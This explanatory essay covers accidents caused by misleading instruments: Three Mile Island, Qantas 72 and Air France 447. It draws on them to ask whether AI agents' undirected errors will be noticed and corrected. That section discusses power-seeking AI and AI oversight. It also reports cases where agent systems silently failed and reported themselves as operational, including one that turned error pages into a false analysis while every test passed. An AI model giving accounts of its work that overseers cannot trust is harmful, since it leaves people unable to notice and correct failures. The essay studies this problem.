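# Misleading instruments in nuclear and aviation accidents as a precedent for AI errors that corrupt diagnosis

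## Instruments, diagnosis and the question about AI

Nuclear plant operators and airline pilots can directly observe very little of what they control. Nobody can look into a working reactor core, and a pilot flying over the ocean at night cannot directly sense how fast the air is moving past the wing. They rely on indications, meaning any information about the state of a system that comes from a display, light, alarm or report. When something breaks, they use the same indications to work out what has broken. This usually works well enough. If a pump stops, for example, its gauge drops to zero and someone goes to look at it.

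Some faults also corrupt the instrument readings that people need to find them. Engineers in the nuclear and aviation industries have had to deal with this problem, and three accidents, each the subject of a long official inquiry, show different forms of it.

In three accidents, instruments gave misleading information without anyone intending to deceive. At the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in 1979, a control-room light showed only that the signal to close a relief valve had been sent, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. The valve stayed open, and the reactor lost coolant for more than two hours. On Qantas Flight 72 in 2008, flight control computers pitched an Airbus A330 nose-down because one of its three air data units had sent them wrong values for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, according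 to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011). On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice crystals probably blocked the airspeed probes, the speed readings went wrong, and the crew never recognised the stall, or loss of lift, that followed.

### From the state of a machine to somebody's action

An indication reaches the person who acts on it through a chain:

physical state → sensor → processing → display → operator's belief → action

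A home heating system has all of these links. In winter, a house might have a furnace and a smart thermostat set to 68°F. The physical state is the air temperature in the house and, separately, whether the furnace is burning. The furnace can stop for ordinary reasons, such as a tripped circuit breaker or a furnace door left open. Such a fault is easy to deal with as long as the rest of the chain works.

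A thermostat's sensor measures the air immediately around it, which may be warmer or cooler than the rest of the room. *The best thermostat placement for energy efficiency*, a guide from the Ontario conservation programme Save on Energy, warns that placing a thermostat above an air vent, near a window or in direct sun can cause false readings and make the heating run unnecessarily. In *When Smart Thermostats Are Dumb*, Peffer, Pantelic and colleagues (2022) tested commercial models in a climate chamber at the University of California, Berkeley, comparing the displayed temperatures with readings from laboratory sensors at 68°F and 75°F. They found that a lit colour screen can warm the thermostat's sensor and throw the reading out by as much as 4°F.

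Electronics then convert the sensor's signal into a number and, if it is below the target, send the furnace a command to start. A correct reading can still produce a wrong command, for instance if the installer configured the thermostat for a different kind of heating. Calibration at this stage can also introduce errors. If an owner subtracts 4°F to cancel the warmth of a lit screen, the reading will be 4°F too low whenever the screen is dark.

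Many thermostats display the words "heat on" or a small flame. Honeywell Home's *Why is my heat not working?*, a help page for owners, explains that this means the thermostat is calling for heat. It doesn't show that the furnace is burning. Most people presumably read "heat on" as "the heating is running", and someone who believes that will turn up the target temperature or go to bed instead of checking for a tripped circuit breaker.

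An automated system can act on an instrument reading without an operator forming any belief about it. A thermostat controls a furnace using a reading that no one has looked at, and the computers on Qantas 72 acted on the angle-of-attack values without a pilot judging them first.

With the screen lit again, the air in the house is at 64°F, but the sensor reads 68°F. That matches the target, so the thermostat doesn't call for heat. The display shows 68 and no flame, and the furnace is off, as it should be in a house at 68°F. Everything on the display is consistent because it all comes from one sensor that reads 4°F too high. The only clue is that the people in the house are cold, and they may well trust the display over how they feel.

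### Commands, flags and independent channels

The words "heat on" describe a commanded state, the state that a person or a controller has told a system to take. The commanded state nearly always matches the actual state, so an operator can easily mistake a light that shows the command for one that shows what the system is doing. The two states differ when the system fails to carry out the command, which is also when the operator most needs to know the actual state.

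A direct indication comes from the equipment itself, such as a flame detector in the burner or a switch that a valve stem presses when the valve closes. An inferred indication comes from a command or from some other quantity, such as warm air at a vent, which suggests that the furnace is running. Some inferred indications are much better evidence than others. The "heat on" message would look the same with the furnace unplugged, but the air at the vent would go cold, so the air is much better evidence that the furnace is running. A direct indication can still be wrong, since a switch can stick, but it rules out the mistake of assuming that a command was carried out because it was sent.

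A device can also send a validity flag with a reading to show whether other equipment may use it. A computer that receives an "invalid" flag can discard the value or turn to another source. But the flag itself can mislead, because it catches only the faults that someone designed a test for. The faulty unit on Qantas 72 flagged its inertial outputs, such as pitch attitude, as invalid while sending wrong airspeeds and angles of attack as valid data. The ATSB found that none of the unit's built-in tests could detect that type of problem in the air data.

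The usual remedy for a misleading instrument is to compare it with an independent channel, a second source of information that does not share the first one's sensor, data or cause of failure. With three or more readings of one quantity, a computer can use voting, which means taking the middle or majority value and ignoring the outlier. Voting doesn't work when several supposedly separate channels fail for one shared reason, which is called common-cause failure, because the wrong readings are then the majority.

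In one of the Berkeley tests, Peffer and colleagues mounted the thermostats on boards facing heated panels that stood in for a warm window, with surface temperatures from 86°F to about 108°F. They had wrapped their own two reference sensors in aluminium foil to shield them from radiant heat. A vote among the thermostats would do little to correct an error that the panels caused in all of them, however many thermostats took part. The two sensors in foil measured the same air but were not vulnerable to radiant heat in the same way.

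A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that each of three sensors is wrong for one hour in every thousand, so that *p* = 0.001, and that a computer uses the middle value. If the sensors fail independently, the middle value can be wrong only when at least two sensors are wrong at once, which has a probability of 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, or about three hours in a million. Now suppose that one failure in ten comes from a cause that affects all three sensors at once. That cause alone makes the middle value wrong for one hour in ten thousand, more than thirty times as often. A fourth or fifth sensor of the same kind would hardly help, because the shared cause would affect it too. If the sensors also happen to be wrong by similar amounts, their readings will agree and appear to confirm one another.

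### Noticing, finding and repairing

People who face a fault have to notice that something is wrong, find out what it is, and repair it. A misleading instrument reading can block one of these tasks without affecting the others, so it matters which one it blocks.

In the house with the warm sensor, the hard part is noticing the fault. In a house with a tripped breaker and "heat on" on the display, the family soon notices because the rooms get cold, but they may look in the wrong place, blaming draughty windows because they think the heating is running. The same message is useful to anyone who reads it as a command for heat rather than as confirmation that the heating is running. Honeywell Home's troubleshooting steps begin with checking that the call for heat has gone out, then move on to configuration, wiring and voltages. If the call has gone out and there is still no heat, the fault probably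 lies somewhere beyond the thermostat.

Repair is often simple, like resetting a breaker, provided there is still time for it. A house can go without heat for an evening without harm, but a few days of hard frost may burst a pipe. Correctability is the prospect that people notice, diagnose and repair a failure before the harm becomes irreversible, so it depends on whether all three tasks fit into the time the physical process allows. An inquiry that establishes the cause of a crash three years later can still lead to repairs that protect other aircraft, but a successful redesign is weak evidence that the people on the spot could have corrected the failure.

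### Why the question comes up for AI

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools, such as editing files or sending messages, and reports on what it has done. Like an instrument reading, the report is an indication of what happened, and it may be the only one anybody reads. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), many deployments run agents without human review of every task, and agents are prone to silent failures, in which the task is incomplete but no error appears and the output can look normal.

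There is a serious argument that such failures will get fixed the way accidents do. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, worries chiefly about AI systems that seek power to reach objectives of their own. He contrasts these with plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns, where the damage, however costly, "remains passive". Contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not resist the cleaning. He allows that AI systems that do not seek power may cause a lot of harm, but they will not try to keep whatever power they have when people move to stop them. He therefore thinks people would very likely notice such a problem and bring it under control before it became an existential catastrophe, by which he means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. His argument concerns only the very worst outcomes and leaves room for serious accidents.

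Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for reassurance in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect the companies that develop and deploy AI to reduce accidents because poorly controlled systems are bad for business. They also expect regulation to fill the gaps, along with auditing, monitoring and fail-safes like those other industries already use. Their argument would apply to many AI failures if Hägele, Gema and colleagues are right to expect, in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), that AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Many failures would then be undirected errors, which do not arise from a system pursuing a goal of its own.

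The objection is to the step from "will not resist correction" to "people will notice". An undirected error has no motive to hide, but it can still spoil the evidence people need to start correcting it, as the valve light at Three Mile Island did. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a case from a personal-assistant system built on language models, which Wu owns and operates. A logging bug saved a web server's error page into a store of text that a model later drew on. The model turned the error messages into a fluent but false industry analysis about a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system delivered the analysis as a routine digest while every automated test passed.

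Wu documented 22 incidents with a silent phase over about eight weeks. The silence lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, and in roughly 70% of the silent failures a person looking at the output caught the problem. The figures come from one system and include only failures that somebody eventually found, so they cannot show how common such failures are elsewhere. In every case covered by *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the failing component reported itself as operational, and only wrong output downstream or an outside audit led to detection. This is partly true by definition, since a component that reported its own failure would not count as silent.

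Defenders and critics of the reassuring view can both accept all of these cases, with defenders pointing out that people did eventually notice and critics pointing to the 60 days. They disagree about whether the people responsible for an AI system will have a source of information that the error has not affected, and whether anybody will look at it in time.

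## Three Mile Island, 1979: the valve light and the disbelieved readings

The operators at Three Mile Island had several sources of information that the misleading valve light did not affect. They noticed some of these within the first half-hour, but either attributed them to something else or did not recognise what they meant.

The Three Mile Island station is on an island in the Susquehanna River near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The accident happened in TMI-2, the second of the station's two reactors. Metropolitan Edison (Met Ed) ran the station for its parent company, General Public Utilities (GPU), and Babcock & Wilcox (B&W) had supplied the reactor. President Jimmy Carter set up the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The commission took the clock times in its account from a summary of events that its technical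 staff compiled.

### How the reactor uses water

TMI-2 was a pressurised water reactor, in which pumps pushed water past the uranium fuel in the core to carry away the heat released as its atoms split. The water was at roughly 600°F, well above the 212°F at which water boils in an open pan. Water boils at a higher temperature under pressure, so TMI-2 normally kept it liquid by holding it at about 2,155 pounds per square inch (psi), nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure.

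This water stays in a closed loop. It flows from the core to the steam generators, where it runs through thin tubes and heats a separate stream of water outside them, the feedwater. The feedwater boils, and its steam drives the turbine that generates electricity. The cooled loop water then returns to the core.

Control rods can stop the splitting of atoms in about a second, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat. Just after a shutdown, this decay heat is about 6% of what the reactor was producing before, which is enough to wreck the core if water no longer covers it. The operators therefore have to keep the fuel under water and the pressure high enough to stop the water from boiling. Engineers call the boiling point at a given pressure the saturation point.

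A pipe connects the loop to a tall tank, the pressurizer, which holds water at the bottom and a cushion of steam at the top. Heaters in the tank boil a little water to raise the pressure, and a spray of cooler water condenses some steam to lower it. In normal running this is the only steam in the system. The rest of the loop is full, so adding or losing water raises or lowers the level in the pressurizer. TMI-2 had no gauge for the water level around the core, and its operators used the pressurizer level to judge how much water was in the whole system.

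They had also learned to fear a pressurizer that was too full. If water fills the tank, the steam cushion disappears and the system "goes solid". Water hardly compresses, so a small change in its volume then causes a large change in pressure, which is hard to control and may damage equipment.

The pilot-operated relief valve sits at the top of the pressurizer and opens to let out steam when the pressure gets too high. An electromagnet opens a small pilot valve, and steam pressure then pushes the main valve open. When the current to the electromagnet stops, both valves should close. The escaping steam runs down a drain pipe to a tank on the floor of the containment building, which surrounds the reactor. Because a relief valve can stick open, the same line also has a block valve, which operators can close from the control room.

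### The first eight minutes

At 36 seconds past 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, with the reactor at 97% of full power, the pumps that supplied feedwater to the steam generators began to stop. They probably stopped because water had leaked into the compressed-air lines that operated the valves on the plant's water purifiers. A maintenance crew was trying to unclog one of the purifiers at the time. Water had leaked into the air lines at least twice before. Without feedwater there would soon be no steam, so the plant automatically shut down the turbine.

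The loop water could no longer get rid of its heat, so it grew hotter and expanded, and the pressure rose to 2,255 psi. The relief valve opened, as designed. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and ended the nuclear reaction. The pressure began to fall, and at 13 seconds, when it reached 2,205 psi, the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open for two hours and 22 minutes.

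Three emergency feedwater pumps had started automatically, but a closed valve on each of the two emergency lines kept their water from reaching the steam generators. The control panel had a light for each valve, and both lights correctly showed that the valves were closed. An operator saw that the pumps were running but missed the lights. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of them, and nobody knows why he missed the other. Staff may have left the valves closed after a test two days earlier, or someone may have closed them by mistake that morning.

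The steam generators boiled dry in under two minutes. Eight minutes into the accident, Craig Faust, one of the two control room operators, found the closed valves and opened them. The eight-minute delay did not significantly affect the outcome, but it added another problem while the crew were trying to understand the first.

At 13 seconds the operators turned on a pump to add water, because water shrinks as it cools and they expected to need more of it. The pressurizer level began to rise at 48 seconds. At about two minutes, the loop pressure had dropped so far that two high pressure injection pumps, part of the reactor's emergency cooling system, came on automatically and delivered about 1,000 gallons a minute. The pressurizer level kept rising. About two and a half minutes later Edward Frederick, the other operator, shut one pump down and cut the flow from the second to less than 100 gallons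 a minute. Within about a minute, the water in the loop reached saturation and started to boil.

### The light

The misleading valve light was an attempt to learn from an earlier failure. The relief valve at TMI-2 had stuck open a year before the accident, and the Commission found that the light was added to the control room after that incident.

The light was on when the valve's electromagnet had current and off when it didn't. Cutting the current was the command to close the valve, so the light showed the valve's commanded state. On 28 March the current stopped on schedule, the light went out, and the crew concluded that the valve had closed.

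An unlit lamp did rule out one kind of failure, in which a faulty control circuit keeps the current on. It could not show whether the valve itself had moved. Suppose that the current has stopped and that the operator wants to know whether the valve has closed or stuck:

P(light off | valve closed) = P(light off | valve stuck open) = 1

Seeing the light off should not have changed an operator's estimate of the chance that the valve had jammed mechanically. That chance was not negligible, because relief valves had stuck open nine times at B&W plants before the accident. B&W had not told its customers about those failures.

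Without the light, operators would have had to judge the valve's position from the pressure in the loop and the temperature of the drain pipe, both of which were abnormal that morning. The light was therefore probably worse than no light at all, because it led the crew to believe the valve was closed before they had reason to check. They relied on it and, according to the Commission, "did not heed other indications".

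Met Ed's quality assurance programme covered only equipment that the company classed as "safety-related", which did not include the relief valve. Yet a relief valve that sticks open lets coolant escape from the reactor's cooling system, which engineers call a loss-of-coolant accident. The plant's emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve did not state that coolant would keep escaping until someone closed the block valve.

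### Why the water level rose as water escaped

The pressurizer's level gauge was probably working, though early accounts of the accident included the conjecture that it had failed. The pressurizer was filling up while the system as a whole was losing water.

The water level in the pressurizer rose for three reasons. At first, the operators' pump was adding more water than the relief valve was letting out. Then the steam generators boiled dry, and the water in the loop heated up and expanded. The third and most important reason began five and a half minutes into the accident, when the loop water started to boil. Steam takes up much more room than the water it comes from, so the bubbles pushed water out of the loop and into the pressurizer.

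Something similar happens when someone opens a bottle of fizzy drink too quickly. The pressure drops, bubbles form throughout the liquid, and the drink rises up the neck and overflows. Someone who could see only the neck would think the bottle was too full.

A simple formula shows why the gauge was reliable in normal running and so misleading in this accident. Let *W* be the volume of all the liquid water in the system, *L* the volume of the loop outside the pressurizer, and *S* the volume of any steam in the loop. The volume of water in the pressurizer is then

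*P* = *W* − *L* + *S*

*L* is fixed by the size of the pipes and vessels. In normal operation *S* is zero, so *P* rises and falls by exactly as much as *W*. For example, a hypothetical system with 80,000 gallons of room in the loop and 86,000 gallons of water has 6,000 gallons in the pressurizer. If 10,000 gallons escape while steam bubbles in the loop grow to 14,000 gallons, the pressurizer then holds 76,000 − 80,000 + 14,000 = 10,000 gallons. The level has risen by two-thirds even though the system has lost more than a tenth of its water.

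Frederick testified that the rapid rise in water level made him think the injection was excessive and the system would soon go solid. His training had prepared him to think this. The operators then also drained water from the loop through the let-down system, the piping for removing excess water. According to the EPRI Journal (1980), the magazine of the electricity industry's research institute, the standard readings suggested that the reactor was overfilling while its coolant was escaping.

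In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of coolant, over a third of the system's capacity, left through the relief valve and the let-down system. The loss averaged 320 gallons a minute. Full injection would have supplied about three times that much, but the throttled pump supplied less than a third of it. The Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut back the injection.

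They had another reading that contradicted the level. Pumping water into a full system should raise its pressure, but the pressure was falling. Falling pressure with a steady temperature after the injection started was a clear sign of a leak. Pressure and temperature were both on display, but the Commission found that no instrument directly showed that this combination meant the water was turning to steam. The crew would have had to work that out from printed tables. They knew the general idea of saturation, but nobody had specifically trained them in the danger of boiling in the core.

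George Kunder, the unit's superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 a.m. and was immediately puzzled. He testified that he had never seen the pressurizer level go off the top of its scale while the pressure was low, because the two had always moved together. He recognized that something was very unusual, but this did not lead him to the stuck valve. The crew later described the accident as a combination of events they had never encountered in the plant or in simulator training.

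### Two hours of other evidence

The drain pipe was the best place to look for a stuck-open relief valve, because escaping steam would heat the pipe. One emergency procedure listed a pipe temperature of 200°F as a sign of an open valve, and another required operators to close the block valve at 130°F. But the relief valve or one nearby had been leaking slightly, so the pipe had been well above 130°F for weeks, and nobody had closed the block valve. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, recalled seeing temperatures of about 198°F in the logs and occasionally just over 200°F. A reading that should have stood out therefore looked only slightly worse than normal.

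Zewe remembered the pipe being at around 230°F that morning, though it reached 285°F according to the recorded data. He reasoned that the valve had opened briefly and the pipe was still cooling. This was a sensible explanation for the first few minutes, and the operators had little information about what temperature to expect after the valve opened. It became less sensible with time, because a pipe cools once the steam stops. Comparing readings taken half an hour apart would have been a good test, but Zewe seems to have thought he had already explained the temperature.

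The tank at the end of the drain pipe was filling too, but its gauges were on the back of the control panel, where an operator at the main controls could not see them. The Commission criticised the panel for keeping key indicators there. At 4:11 a.m., an alarm signalled high water in the sump, the pit at the bottom of the containment building. At 4:15, a disc on the tank, made to burst before the tank does, gave way and let slightly radioactive water onto the containment floor.

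At about 4:20 a.m. someone in the neighbouring auxiliary building telephoned Frederick to report that an instrument there showed more than six feet of water in the sump. Frederick checked the control room computer, which gave the same reading, and he believed it. He could not tell where the water was coming from, and it might have been radioactive, so he recommended stopping the sump pumps to keep it inside the containment. By the time the pumps stopped at about 4:39 a.m., they may have moved 8,000 gallons into the auxiliary building. His caution makes it hard to argue that the crew simply ignored their instruments, but he did not connect the water in the sump to the relief valve.

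The temperature and pressure inside the containment building were also rising, so the operators turned on its fans and cooling equipment, which limited the pressure without fixing its cause. TMI-2's containment was designed to seal automatically when the pressure inside reached about 4 psi, but not in response to radiation or the start of emergency cooling. With the coolers running, it did not seal itself for nearly four hours. The delay had little effect on how much radioactivity escaped, but an automatic seal at, say, 4:30 a.m. would have been a warning that was hard to dismiss.

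Around the same time, instruments that count neutrons in the core read above normal because steam bubbles were forcing water away from the fuel rods. The operators did not recognise this sign either.

More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident while the operators were reading these instruments, and they had no way to suppress the minor ones. Burns and Roe, which designed the plant's buildings and control room, had recognised during the design work that too many alarms would be dangerous, but never resolved the problem. The alarm printer fell more than an hour and a half behind and jammed at one point, and some of the information was permanently lost. Faust testified that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. Alarms had meant little even before the accident; one shift supervisor said that the control room had never had fewer than 52 lit.

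Shortly after 5 a.m. the four pumps that drove water around the loop began to shake badly because they were now pumping steam as well as water. The operators feared that the shaking would damage the pumps or the pipes. Following their training, they shut down two pumps at 5:14 a.m. and the other two 27 minutes later. This ended the forced flow of coolant past the fuel. The water level fell below the top of the core, and the exposed fuel became so hot that its zirconium cladding, the metal tubes around it, reacted with steam and gave off hydrogen. By about 6 a.m. radiation alarms in the containment building indicated that some of the cladding had burst.

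### How the block valve came to be closed

Just after 6 a.m. Kunder joined a conference call with two Met Ed managers and Leland Rogers, B&W's representative at the site. In Rogers's account, he asked whether anyone had closed the block valve. Kunder did not know and sent someone to find out, and the answer soon came back that it was shut. The operators closed it at 6:22 a.m.

It isn't clear that Rogers's question was the reason the crew closed the block valve. Frederick testified at one point that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it, and at another that the crew did it because they could think of nothing else to do. These versions may all be partly true. If the crew had simply run out of ideas, closing the valve was hardly a diagnosis. If Rogers or the supervisor prompted it, the idea came from someone who had not spent the previous two hours believing that the relief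 valve was shut. A fresh look at the existing evidence may have helped the crew more than another instrument would have.

Closing the valve stopped the leak, but the operators still did not think the reactor was short of water. At 6:48 a.m., as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core may have been out of the water. For reasons the inquiry could not explain, the operators did not turn the injection pumps back up until almost an hour after closing the valve, and then ran them for only 18 minutes. They restored a high flow at 8:26 a.m., and it probably took until about 10:30 a.m. to cover the core.

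The Commission estimated that the cladding had failed on around 90% of the fuel rods, but it could not determine how much fuel had melted. Years later, after cleanup crews opened the reactor, engineers established that about half the core had melted. The containment largely worked, and some 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped to the environment, compared with 7.5 million that stayed in the reactor's cooling loop.

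### The thermometers and the thud

The most direct evidence of what had happened to the fuel came from thermocouples, electrical thermometers at the top of the core. The plant's computer printed question marks for any temperature above 700°F, the top of its programmed range. Technicians then measured the thermocouple signals by hand and got some temperatures above 2,000°F and others far too low to make sense. Their supervisors took the spread as a sign that the thermocouples were unreliable and discounted the high readings along with the low ones. The Commission found that several instruments went off their scales during the accident because nobody had designed them to follow the course of an accident.

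By about 8 a.m. the radiation levels had convinced Gary Miller, the station manager, that fuel was damaged, but he testified that he still did not really believe the core had been uncovered to any substantial degree. Late that morning he and his staff tried to lower the pressure in the loop. They reopened the block valve at 11:38 a.m. and cut the injection sharply, which exposed the core a second time.

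At 1:50 p.m. people in the control room heard a thud. Hydrogen from the overheated cladding had escaped into the containment building and exploded. A chart recorder registered a sudden 28 psi rise in pressure, and Michael Ross, a Met Ed supervisor, looked at the chart within a minute or two. He later testified that the staff dismissed the spike as a possible instrument malfunction. Rogers said that people had taken the noise for a ventilation damper slamming shut. Nobody recognised the explosion until late the next day.

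Each explanation was plausible by itself, but together they required a damper to slam and a pressure instrument to fail at the same moment. A single event causing both the noise and the reading was much more likely. The staff seem to have considered the two pieces of evidence separately and never had to defend the coincidence.

They also had little reason to expect hydrogen. During TMI-2's licensing, Met Ed had claimed that even a large pipe break would not produce a significant concentration of hydrogen for weeks, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that regulates reactors, had agreed. In the accident, the core produced enough hydrogen for an explosion within ten hours.

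A later filing in NRC records lists facts that pointed to a real explosion and a damaged core. The relief valve had been open or leaking for about two hours, during which the operators had throttled the injection. The hot leg, the pipe that carries water from the core to the steam generators, had been above 700°F. Water could not have stayed liquid at that temperature and the pressures in the loop, so steam must have been cooling at least part of the core. Someone who had accepted these facts would have expected hydrogen and taken the spike seriously. But by the time of the spike, the people in the control room had disbelieved or misread several of them, and each reading they rejected made the next one seem stranger.

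Investigators later had a better record than the crew did because a data recorder, the reactimeter, had preserved a great deal of information. B&W had installed it temporarily during the plant's startup and never removed it. The NRC did not require plants to have one.

### Davis-Besse and the warnings

Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had already made the mistake with the injection pumps on 24 September 1977, when the relief valve on their reactor, also made by B&W, stuck open. The pressurizer level rose as the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the high pressure injection, apparently because they relied on the rising level. The reactor was running at only 9% power, someone closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, and the plant came to no serious harm.

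The low power mattered because decay heat depends on the power a reactor has been running at. The TMI-2 core had been running at 97% power, so it had far more heat to lose, and the crew left the valve open about seven times as long.

Engineers at B&W understood the event's significance. A principal engineer named Kelly, whose unit checked that the parts of a plant worked together, wrote a memorandum about it, according to interviews and depositions held by the NRC. Bert Dunn, a senior B&W engineer, said in his deposition, also in the NRC's records, that he had discussed the problem with a colleague even before Kelly wrote. Dunn then wrote his own memorandum, 13 months before the accident at Three Mile Island. He pointed out that the operators had wrongly turned off the emergency cooling, said that luck had prevented a serious accident, and urged B&W in the strongest terms to send out clear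 instructions. He thought it quite possible that, at full power, the core would have been uncovered and the fuel damaged. B&W sent no new instructions to the plants.

Warnings also came from outside B&W. In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make the same error, but the NRC did not notify the utilities. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity company, analysed how operators might respond to a rising level and a falling pressure. B&W received his report in April 1978, took nine months to reply and never passed his concern on to the utilities that had bought its reactors.

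The Commission judged that Dunn's warning could have prevented the accident if B&W had heeded it. This seems right if B&W had responded by changing the operating procedures or its own training courses, which the TMI-2 operators attended. A general notice to utilities might have achieved less. At Met Ed, technical analysts without nuclear backgrounds screened reports from other plants, and the reports could take months to reach the training department's reviewer, who often took several more months to read them. The department held one two-hour class a year on experience at other plants.

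Behind these failures was a wider assumption that the dangerous accident would be large and sudden. The NRC concentrated its reviews on big pipe breaks, which happen too fast for operators to do much. Its predecessor's Reactor Safety Study of 1974 had found that small leaks were much more likely and could have the same consequences. From that study's estimates, the Commission concluded that the United States should already have expected an accident like Three Mile Island, since its reactors had by then run for a total of more than 400 years.

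### Who was to blame

Other investigations concluded that the fundamental cause was operator error. The case for this view is strong. The emergency cooling came on automatically, and the operators turned it down. Had they left it alone, the stuck valve would have been a minor problem. They had two hours to reconsider. Their procedure required them to close the block valve when the drain pipe got hot, and the falling pressure was inconsistent with a reactor full of water.

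The Commission accepted that the accident would have been minor if the operators had kept the cooling on, and it called inappropriate operator action the major factor that turned the incident into a serious accident. But it said this did not explain why trained people acted as they did, and it pointed to poor training, confusing procedures, a badly designed control room and lessons from earlier accidents that had never reached the operators. Given these problems, it was convinced that such an accident was "eventually inevitable".

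Davis-Besse is the best evidence for the Commission's side. Another crew, with the same make of reactor, saw the same pair of readings and made the same mistake, and engineers then predicted it would happen again. Carelessness by four men on one shift cannot explain an error that outsiders could foresee from the equipment and the training. The supervisors and engineers who arrived at Three Mile Island later that morning also had difficulty analysing events, though they had not been under the pressure of the first minutes.

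The operators still made mistakes. The drain pipe stayed hot, yet nobody tried closing the block valve for more than two hours, though this would have been an easy test. But the plant had ignored the procedure that called for closing it for weeks, and managers had tolerated this, so the blame for that failure also extends beyond the control room.

GPU sued B&W for failing to pass on what it had learned from Davis-Besse. B&W answered that the operators had turned off a working safety system. The companies settled in 1983 without a verdict. The Commission's findings support part of each argument. B&W had kept quiet about nine stuck valves and had let Dunn's warning drop. Met Ed believed that the water in its own reactor had reached saturation in an incident a year before the accident, but did not emphasise to its operators that this was dangerous. It had also misread a B&W analysis of small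 leaks and written the misreading into its emergency procedure.

The NRC commissioned a separate inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, which reported in January 1980. Rogovin's group agreed that the operators had erred by interfering with the automatic cooling, and it too listed causes outside their control, including poor training, misleading instruments and the design of the control room.

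A TMI-2 operator had complained to his superiors about the control room after an incident in April 1978, but the company had changed nothing. The members of the Kemeny Commission disagreed about whether the industry needed to rebuild its control rooms completely, but all of them thought a few fairly cheap improvements would have made the accident much easier to manage.

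## Nuclear control rooms from 1979 to Fukushima

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started with the cheap improvements. In July 1979, less than four months after the accident, it gave reactor owners until 1 January 1980 to write procedures for the instruments they already had and to schedule installation of a meter that would warn of boiling. Any new instruments the owners proposed were due a year later. The NRC published the full list of requirements in November 1980 as *Clarification of TMI Action Plan Requirements*, usually called NUREG-0737. In December 1980, a companion document, *Instrumentation for Light-Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants to Assess Plant and Environs Conditions* (Regulatory Guide 1.97), listed the quantities that operators need to read in an accident and the range each instrument should cover.

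The NRC had been working on instruments for monitoring accidents before Three Mile Island. According to the NRC's *Item 34 instruments monitoring radiation and process variables during accidents*, the aim was to give operators usable readings even in conditions far worse than the plant's designers had assumed. Staff finished the technical work in 1979, but the accident overtook their plan for implementing it.

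Regulatory Guide 1.97 contains three general rules that bear on misleading indications. Instruments should stay on scale throughout an accident. Designers had sometimes chosen a range to suit the alarm point instead. Sensors should measure the desired quantity directly, and an indirect measurement is acceptable only if analysis shows it is unambiguous. If two displays of the same quantity might disagree in a way that leads operators to defeat a safety system, the plant should have an additional independent channel. That channel can be of the same kind or measure a different quantity with a known relationship to the first. The second option usually protects better against common-cause failure.

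### What each instrument added

The NRC required a positive indication that a relief valve was open or closed, taken from either a detector of the valve's position or the flow in its discharge pipe, because the light at Three Mile Island had shown only the command sent to the valve. Flow is still indirect evidence of the valve's position, but unlike the light, it can distinguish a closed valve from one stuck open. Regulatory Guide 1.97 gives the range of the indication as "closed-not closed". That is enough for a crew to know to close the block valve, but it doesn't show how much coolant is escaping or help with a leak anywhere else.

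The meter that warns of boiling is a subcooling meter. It takes the pressure of the loop water, looks up the boiling point at that pressure, and subtracts the actual temperature:

subcooling margin = boiling point at the measured pressure − measured temperature

A positive margin means the water is below its boiling point. During normal operation at TMI-2, the gauge pressure was 2,155 psi. Steam tables use absolute pressure, which includes about 15 psi from the atmosphere. At the resulting 2,170 psi, water boils at about 647°F. The water was at roughly 600°F, so the margin was about 47°F.

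For much of the first hour of the accident, the pressure gauge read roughly 1,015 psi and the loop temperature was roughly 550°F. The absolute pressure was therefore about 1,030 psi, at which water boils at about 548°F (steam tables give 544.6°F at 1,000 psi and 550.5°F at 1,050 psi). The margin below boiling was −2°F, which is zero within the accuracy of the instruments, so the water was boiling. Nobody in the control room did this calculation. The meter does it using the same pressure and temperature sensors, so it is wrong whenever they are.

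The meter also doesn't measure how much steam there is. A boiling mixture of water and steam stays at the same temperature and pressure whether it is 1% or 90% steam, so the margin remains at zero while the loop empties. The meter doesn't show why the loop reached the boiling point either. An NRC reviewer explained at a meeting that this can happen because coolant is leaking, or because the steam generators are removing too much heat and the water has shrunk. In the second case the core may never be in danger.

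Thermometers above the core help to distinguish these cases, because steam leaving the core is close to the boiling point when the fuel is covered and much hotter when part of it is exposed. TMI-2 had thermocouples there, but its computer printed question marks above 700°F. The NRC later asked for readings up to at least 1,800°F, a core map of the thermocouple readings, and a record of how the temperatures had changed. The staff in 1979 could have used such a map to see whether the high readings they discounted came from neighbouring positions.

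These thermometers measure the steam above the fuel rather than the fuel itself. A 2010 review for the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency found that in experiments the thermometers reacted late, sometimes by minutes, and read up to several hundred degrees below the hottest cladding. The *In Core Monitoring Rulemaking Petition* (2015) drew on such experiments to argue that the NRC should require thermometers at several heights inside the core. The petition was a work of advocacy, but its claim about the delay was correct.

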